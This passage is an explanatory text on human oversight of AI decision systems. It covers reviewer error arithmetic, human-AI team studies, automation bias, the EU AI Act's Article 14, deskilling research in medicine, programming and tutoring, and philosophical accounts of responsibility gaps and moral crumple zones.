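Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrules. Review reduces the number of errors only if *ce* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*), which means

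*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

With an error rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 19. An officer who wrongly overrules 2 percent of correct recommendations must then catch more than 38 percent of the errors. If the officer catches only 30 percent, the rate of wrongful overrulings must be below about 1.6 percent. Cutting that rate from 2 to 1 percent helps almost as much as raising the catch rate from 30 to 50 percent.

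The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the system were wrong in only 1 percent of cases, it would make 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and the same officer would wrongly overturn about 20 correct recommendations. Even if the officer caught all 10 errors, the final decisions would include more mistakes than the system made alone.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a system error does more than about 1.3 times (19/15) as much harm as one the officer adds, the original review is worthwhile after all. The calculation also assumes that an officer who spots an error replaces it with the right answer, which is a safe assumption for a yes-or-no decision but not for setting a credit limit.

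A bank can estimate the catch rate by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and removing the planted ones before they affect anyone. With 80 planted errors, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Knowing that some errors are planted may also keep officers alert. Wrongful overrulings are harder to measure because it takes thousands of cases to distinguish a rate of 2 percent from one of 1.6 percent. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

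### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the number of standard deviations between two average results.

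The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single research team, with equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
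| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, though they did not test it.

The pattern has held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found that pairing people with AI produced a gain of 0.53 over people alone but a loss of 0.35 compared with the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer-reviewed experiments lag behind the newest models, so AI is now probably the stronger partner in more tasks than these figures suggest.

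People and AI together did better in experiments where they handled different parts of a task. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, but it suggests that the loan officer would be more useful phoning applicants and checking documents than repeating the system's calculation.

Trials of AI assistance for doctors have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one trial, and that in another it raised their scores on patient-care tasks but they took longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

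In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published figures imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5 percent of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and the physicians could not examine a patient and find information CORA lacked. Their ability to do that in practice is a large part of the case for having a physician there.

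CORA's sources made its mistakes more persuasive. When its advice was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the advice, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

Other results are more encouraging. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but pathologists adopted a wrong prediction and did worse because of it in only 12. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where a statistical test detected no difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. The doctors with the chatbot evidently did not copy its output wholesale, but the test did not measure whether they would have caught its errors.

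### Deciding first, and other remedies

One way to counter automation bias is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants immediately saw its advice and an explanation, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

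When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice chose the same wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the three designs that made people think. These designs also raised the share of right answers on those questions from 8 to 27 percent, but people without AI got 49 percent right.

Across all questions, the designs did not improve accuracy. People caught more of the AI's errors but presumably rejected more of its good advice. They also rated the system as more complex, and the better a design protected them from wrong advice, the less they tended to like and trust it. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is best.

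Deciding first also takes longer, because the officer has to work through the whole application before the system can help. Even a 30-second wait adds more than eight hours over 1,000 applications. It therefore seems sensible to reserve these designs for cases where a mistake would be serious, or for a random sample used to see how officers decide without advice.

Showing the AI's uncertainty takes less time, but the evidence that it helps is weak. In the meal experiment, the warning worked no better than an explanation alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. An uncertainty score could still help the bank decide which applications to send to an officer, if the system is wrong more often when the score is high.

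### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems such as the bank's. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover the overseer's needs unevenly.

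| Need | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Whether they know anything the system doesn't |
| Understanding | They can understand its capacities and limitations | How well, and who checks |
| Time | Nothing explicit beyond "necessary support" | How many cases one person may review |
| Authority | They can disregard or reverse the output and stop the system | Whether overruling it harms their career |
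| Alertness | They can remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness reduces it |

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the last of these provisions. A provider might think a notice about automation bias is enough, even though tiredness, workload and the working environment also contribute to the bias. The deployer controls many of these causes, but the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. A violation would also be hard to prove, because a single bad decision doesn't show that the overseer was biased.

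They also warn that measures against automation bias can make people reject the system's advice too often. If a warning raises the loan officer's catch rate from 30 to 40 percent but also raises wrongful overrulings from 2 to 3 percent, total errors increase from 54 to 58.5.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two independent reviewers with the loan officer's original rates, either of whom could block an output, would catch 51 percent of the errors but wrongly block about 4 percent of correct outputs, for a total of 62 errors. The rule is still reasonable if a false match can lead to an arrest and a missed match only to another search. Two people who see the same suggestion may also make the same mistake, and then the second adds less protection.

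A bank may be subject to the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions even when an officer makes the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point to the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively. A bank whose officers almost always follow the score should therefore expect these restrictions to apply.

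The oversight duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already in use when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank therefore has an incentive to launch its lending system before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes.

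*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) considers the Act too demanding and argues that the postponement only buys time. That time could be used to work out what effective oversight requires. Before the Act was final, *The European commitment to human-centered technology* (Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues) warned that it left important terms vague because theories of how people interact with AI were still immature. In May 2026, *Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026) still found no human factors standards specific to modern AI systems. A standard could, for example, require providers to test oversight under realistic workloads and report how often people catch the system's errors and how often they wrongly overrule it.

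### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Green thinks oversight rules can do harm even when organisations follow them. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some emphasise human discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that people can't reliably provide any of these forms of oversight, and that the rules therefore make flawed systems look safe and let agencies shift blame to human reviewers.

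Green's best example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court was worried about errors and bias in the risk-scoring tool COMPAS, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green argues that if the tool isn't good enough to use on its own, there is little evidence that a judge's oversight makes it good enough. He thinks the court should have demanded a better tool or kept COMPAS out of sentencing. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before they use it.

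This argument is strongest when a reviewer is used to excuse a system's known faults. It doesn't follow that the system should decide alone, and Green rejects that conclusion. In the bird experiment, removing the people would have cut accuracy from 90 to 73 percent. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

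A reviewer can also limit the harm when a system fails. Suppose a faulty update raises the lending system's error rate from 5 to 20 percent. Before the update, the officer added four errors per 1,000 applications. With the same catch rate and the same rate of wrongful overrulings, the officer now reduces errors from 200 to 156 per 1,000. Reviewing every application would therefore reduce errors overall if the system spent more than about a twelfth of its time at the higher error rate. If failures are rarer, the bank could check a regular sample and introduce full review only when the error rate rises.

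### Supervising many agents

AI agents make oversight harder because they act quickly and one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a bank employee supervises 20 agents, each of which takes one action a minute, such as updating a record or sending an email. The employee has three seconds to review each action. If 1 percent of the 1,200 actions in an hour are wrong, a reviewer with the loan officer's original rates would catch about four of the 12 errors and wrongly stop about 24 correct actions. In practice, nobody could sustain even this performance with three seconds per action.

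The employee can do more good by reviewing fewer actions. Suppose the software sends on only payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. These come to 60 actions an hour and include half of the errors. One in ten of them is wrong, so the employee stops more errors than correct actions if the catch rate is more than nine times the rate of wrongful overrulings. The employee's catch rate is 15 times that rate, which means catching about two errors an hour and wrongly stopping about one correct action. The six errors an hour among the actions not sent for review go through unseen, so the bank should let agents act without approval only where it can undo the result.

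An employee who approves single steps also misses errors that build up. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that an agent's mistaken judgement can become part of a chain in which the agent acts, evaluates the result and plans again. If each step has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error and nothing corrects it, about 40 percent of 50-step tasks end with at least one error. The employee could instead check the plan before the agent starts and the result before it takes effect.

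Article 14 requires a way to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, but a stop button helps only if the employee notices the problem in time. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's accounts may also leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. The bank can test for both problems in a simulation by making one of the 20 agents go wrong, timing how long the employee takes to stop it, and checking the state of the accounts afterwards.

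## Keeping and building users' skills

An employee who stops a faulty agent halfway through moving a customer's accounts has to finish the job by hand, which may be hard if they haven't moved an account in two years. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. But skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator may lose them after a long time only watching the controls. Operators also need more skill than normal when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

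Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills operators had learned under manual control, and that later operators would lack them. A bank could face the same problem. Loan officers who have read payslips for ten years may supervise a lending system well, but new officers who have only seen its recommendations may not.

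Her paper argues from earlier studies and doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this for AI.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

AI can affect skills in three ways, and each requires a different comparison.

| Effect | Example | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | An experienced officer stops noticing forged payslips | The same people's unaided work before and after they use the tool |
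| Never acquiring it | A new officer never learns to notice them | Unaided work by beginners who trained with the tool and without it |
| Performing better only with the tool | An officer catches more forgeries with the software but no more than before without it | Work with the tool and without it |

Losing a skill and failing to acquire one are both forms of deskilling. Performing better only with a tool is not harmful in itself, but an employer may mistake it for learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study that compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for non-technical consultants, whose gains in technical ability did not last once they no longer had AI.

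The comparison also has to keep everything else the same. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments, where AI was available, than in supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap doesn't show how AI affected their learning.

### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. It came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction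 with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

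Other changes might explain the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, or busier doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas, and no comparison centres that didn't use AI. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall, so part of the decline may be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

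In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Yet in an earlier randomised trial, the same product had raised detection by about a fifth. Something other than the AI's absence therefore seems to have lowered detection in the second period. Doctors may have searched less carefully even with the AI on, but a change in the patients would produce the same pattern.

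Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over nearly 28 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change in habits more than in ability, and perhaps easier to reverse. The study justifies a proper trial, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the fall.

### Programmers learning something new

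Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised experiment on whether people acquire a new skill when they work with AI help. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All the participants then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

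The group with AI scored 17 percentage points lower. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group encountered fewer errors during the tasks, a median of one compared with three, so they had less practice fixing them. They were also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

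The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
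| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The participants chose their own way of working, so the results don't establish that people should ask for explanations. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the highest average comes from two people.

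The main result is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned, but it covers only one hour of learning and a quiz straight afterwards. Participants were told to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged copying, and none of them needed the library for their job. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, though Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior, so the study provides little evidence about real beginners. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, whereas many programmers now use agents that do whole tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which seems likely for those who never read the agent's code, but the experiment did not test agents.

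### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a different design could prevent the harm. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students solved practice problems and then took an unaided exam on similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with textbooks and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but withheld the answer.

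| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot improved practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no clear difference to exam scores. Its users performed better only while they had it, so a school that looked only at their practice work would have overestimated their learning. Students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

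However, the guarded tutor differed from the plain chatbot both in giving hints and in having the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The correct solutions matter because the plain chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. If wrong answers had misled students, those with the plain chatbot should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems it often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found little sign of this. They conclude that students used the chatbot as a crutch, and the most common message was "What is the answer?" This inference is reasonable, but they did not test hints and correct solutions separately.

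### Two trials with different results

In 2026, researchers reported two larger trials of AI tutors. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, describes an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. In half the classrooms, teachers used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. The teachers set the goals, wrote opening questions, had students work in pairs with the AI, and then led a discussion. These classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

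*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some grades used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial maths sessions, while others continued with their usual teaching and software. Khanmigo's designers had set it to guide students with questions rather than simply give them answers. The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all students tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

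### What might explain the differences

Withholding answers seems to prevent harm, but it doesn't guarantee learning. Students showed no gain with the guarded tutor in Turkey and a small gain with Khanmigo, though both withheld answers. The gain was larger in Sierra Leone, where Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1 percent of its messages.

How teachers organise the work may matter more. In Sierra Leone, the conversation with the AI was part of the lesson, and 69 percent of students reached the planned 12 hours of use. In Tennessee, students had to seek help themselves, and Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that most students don't use Khanmigo the way they would use a good tutor. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the expected hour. But more use is not always better, because students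 in Turkey evidently used the plain chatbot and learned less.

The lessons that the tutor was compared with also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so ordinary lessons there may have been easier to improve on. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier learning software also had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. The models used in Sierra Leone, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro, were also far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023. A more accurate tutor misleads students less often, but it also makes copying more tempting.

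The trials changed several of these things at once, so they can't show which ones mattered. Researchers could find out by adding groups:

- In Turkey, one group could have had hints without the correct solutions behind them, and another a chatbot that had the solutions and gave them away.
- In Sierra Leone, some classes could have followed the same lesson plans in pairs without Gemini.
- In Tennessee, some grades could have used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

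A trial in ten Taipei high schools shows that this is feasible. According to the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, all students in a five-month Python course had the same AI tutor, but only some got problems in an order adapted to their progress. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam. Comparing existing studies is less informative. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that none of study length, task type or AI platform significantly explained why results differed.

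### Requirements that protect skill

Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. The measures below are therefore plausible but unproven, and a team has to test them in its own setting.

**Hints before answers.** When a trainee at the bank opens an application with a forged payslip, the software could first suggest comparing the tax with the salary, and point out the forgery later. An experienced officer with 40 applications to review needs the answer immediately. The requirement should therefore specify who gets hints and for how long, such as new officers in their first six months.

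Interfaces that make people decide before they see the AI's advice may reduce automation bias, and may also protect users' skills because people practise on every case. But the experiments on these interfaces measured decisions, not learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe a small experiment in one class in which AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question, but the effects on a test a week later were small and imprecise.

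**Scheduled practice without the tool.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The bank could have each officer decide two of the day's 40 applications without the system, then see the system's recommendation before the decision takes effect. The comparison would protect applicants from the officer's mistakes and give the officer feedback to learn from. Ordinary applications contain few rare problems, so the bank would have to add invented ones. For problems nobody has foreseen, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A bank that buys such a system to save money will probably be reluctant to pay for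 the training.

**A test of unaided performance.** The bank can make skill an acceptance criterion:

*Six months after the system's introduction, officers working without it find at least 80 percent of the faults planted in a set of old applications, and no more than five percentage points fewer than they found before its introduction.*

Suppose 20 officers each look for 40 faults before the system is introduced and 40 equally difficult ones afterwards. If they find about 80 percent, the margin of error for the change is roughly four percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same officer tend to be alike. For a single officer, it is almost 18 points. The bank can therefore use the test to judge the system but not individual officers, which may also make them more willing to take it.

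A fall in scores could have another cause, as in Poland, so the bank should introduce the system later at some branches and test officers at all branches at the same times. New officers have no earlier score, so the bank can compare those who trained with the system to those who trained without it.

Someone also has to supervise the test. About 35 percent of participants in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, and about 25 percent in another, used AI when they were supposed to work without it. Asking officers whether they have kept their skills can't replace the test, since the Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less.

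### Which skills to keep

Some skills should be left to machines, and practising them wastes time. Few people would want loan officers to calculate compound interest by hand. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will have less need to remember exact syntax as AI writes more code, but people who oversee AI still need to read code, find errors and understand concepts.

The objection also applies to more impressive skills. Patients care about how many adenomas the doctor and the AI find together. If the AI is always available and the two find more than a skilled doctor would alone, a decline in the doctor's unaided detection may be acceptable. In the Polish study, however, detection with AI was no higher than it had been before the AI was introduced. But the objection will become stronger as AI improves. Bainbridge saw that if a computer makes better decisions than its operator, the operator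 can't check each one and can only judge whether the results are acceptable. People may then need a different skill from the one the machine replaced.

To decide which skills to keep, a team can ask what would happen if nobody had them. The time available is important. Bainbridge argued that failures within seconds require a reliable automatic response, since no amount of practice makes a person fast enough. If such a response is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, a simple and cheap shutdown may be enough, and people need practised skills mainly where stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft. The bank's answers might look like this:

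| Skill | If nobody at the bank had it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating repayments by hand | A second program could check the first | Leave it to the machine |
| Deciding routine applications quickly | Applicants would wait longer during an outage | Leave it to the machine |
| Noticing a suspicious payslip | Forgeries the system misses would get through | Keep it in every officer |
| Reconsidering a refusal | Applicants would have nobody to correct a mistake | Keep it in every officer |
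| Testing the scoring model | The bank would have to trust its supplier | Keep it in a few specialists |

Officers should have a say in this list, because people also value their own skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control. She thought reducing a job to monitoring takes away much of a worker's status and leaves work that is boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

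The skills on the list also depend on one another. Officers may learn to spot a suspicious payslip by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, which they would no longer do if the machine decided all the routine applications. The bank can leave routine applications to the machine once an officer is experienced, but trainees probably need to work through many of them first.

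## Why responsibility goes missing when an AI system fails

Suppose the bank's lending system wrongly refuses a self-employed applicant, and she loses the house she was about to buy. The loan officer had three minutes for her case and followed the system's recommendation. The manager had bought the system from a reputable supplier, whose engineers had never heard of the applicant. If none of them did anything seriously wrong, this may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where harm has occurred but it would not be fitting to hold anyone responsible for it.

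### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn make such gaps unavoidable. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, control passes from the maker to the user through the instructions, written or not. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.
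3. A machine that learns during use changes after it leaves the factory, so its maker can't predict what it will do. If it uses a neural network, nobody can look up what it has learned either. They can only test it.
4. The user often can't supervise the machine, because it has better information or acts too fast.
5. Neither the maker nor the user therefore has enough control, and it would be unjust to blame either of them.

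One of Matthias's examples is a set of elevators that learn from the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, so some errors are part of how they work and not defects. One day an elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen that particular wait. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so it has to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names Robert Sparrow as another philosopher who believes the gap exists.

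The third step is weaker for systems that stop learning before release. If the bank's lending model stays the same between updates, the supplier can test exactly what it sells, although no test covers every possible applicant.

The bigger problem is that Matthias concludes nobody had enough control over an error because nobody could predict it. A manufacturer that knows its elevators will sometimes strand people can set a maximum wait or install an override. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate matter. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97 percent of elevators run close to their optimum, because it doesn't guarantee that a given elevator will avoid errors. But people can be responsible without having that kind of certainty. A driver who speeds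 past a school is to blame for hitting a child, even though the driver couldn't have predicted whether it would happen.

### Four gaps and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias described only one of at least four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Main causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Many people involved, unpredictable and opaque systems | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
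| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | Opaque models, trade secrets | A doctor can't tell a patient why the software led to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | Discretion moves from officials to programmers and private contractors | Contractors can't or won't explain errors in US states' welfare systems |
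| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and can do it | Unclear professional roles, poor training, pressure from superiors | A manager sincerely believes that a product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

The first three gaps appear after something has gone wrong, while the fourth exists beforehand and makes the others more likely. The gaps can also occur separately. The bank might know which manager to blame for a bad lending model and still be unable to tell the applicant why it refused her.

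Opaque technology is only one cause. Political theorists have long written about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. At the bank, an analyst might leave out some self-employed customers because their records are incomplete. An engineer notices a slightly higher error rate for this group and mentions it in the model card. A manager who hasn't read the card sets a cautious threshold for approval, and an officer with too many cases accepts the result. Each contribution looks minor, and nobody knows about all four.

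The same thing could happen with a simple scoring formula that anyone can read. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore argue that AI makes an old problem worse rather than creating a new one. They also warn against "solutionism", the hope that a technical fix (such as a more explainable model) or a new legal rule will be enough. An explainable model would help the officer answer the applicant, but it wouldn't make the manager read the card.

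Gaps in culpability matter partly because people who can expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful. Victims may also find it harder to get compensation. Citing the philosopher John Danaher, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who find nobody to blame may look for a scapegoat.

### When blame lands on the wrong person

When an AI system fails, the blame often falls on the human operator closest to it, even if they had little power to prevent the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

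Her first case is Three Mile Island, where a stuck valve drained cooling water from the reactor while a light indicated that the valve had closed. Much had gone wrong before the operators intervened. A pipe had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Two days before the accident, workers had left other valves closed after a routine test, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

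Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. After the regulator published its findings, an Associated Press story opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the design of the control room only at the end. Elish points out that although designers are human too, "human error" usually means the operator's error.

The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly without some of the usual protections against dangerous manoeuvres. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, and the plane was high enough for this to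 work.

The cockpit's design made this harder in two ways:

- The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. At one point, one pushed forward while the other pulled back.
- When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The correct action therefore seemed to cause the problem.

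French investigators named the sensors, the aircraft's feedback to the crew, training and the crew's responses as causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on this model, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks certification builds such blame into the system. Under US rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Similarly, if the bank's officers must click "approve" on every refusal, the bank could later show that a person made the decision, even if that person had no time to check it.

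A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap in that people do find someone to blame. But the two often occur together, because the operator is easier to blame when it is unclear who else was responsible.

Elish selected a few famous accidents and relied mainly on press coverage, so we don't know how common the pattern is. She also describes an exception, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s after technicians typed commands quickly. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. This suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after an accident, when the public knows what the operator did but not how engineers designed the system.

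Operators still bear some responsibility under Elish's concept. She acknowledges that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, but it is unfair to hold them wholly responsible.

### The death in Tempe

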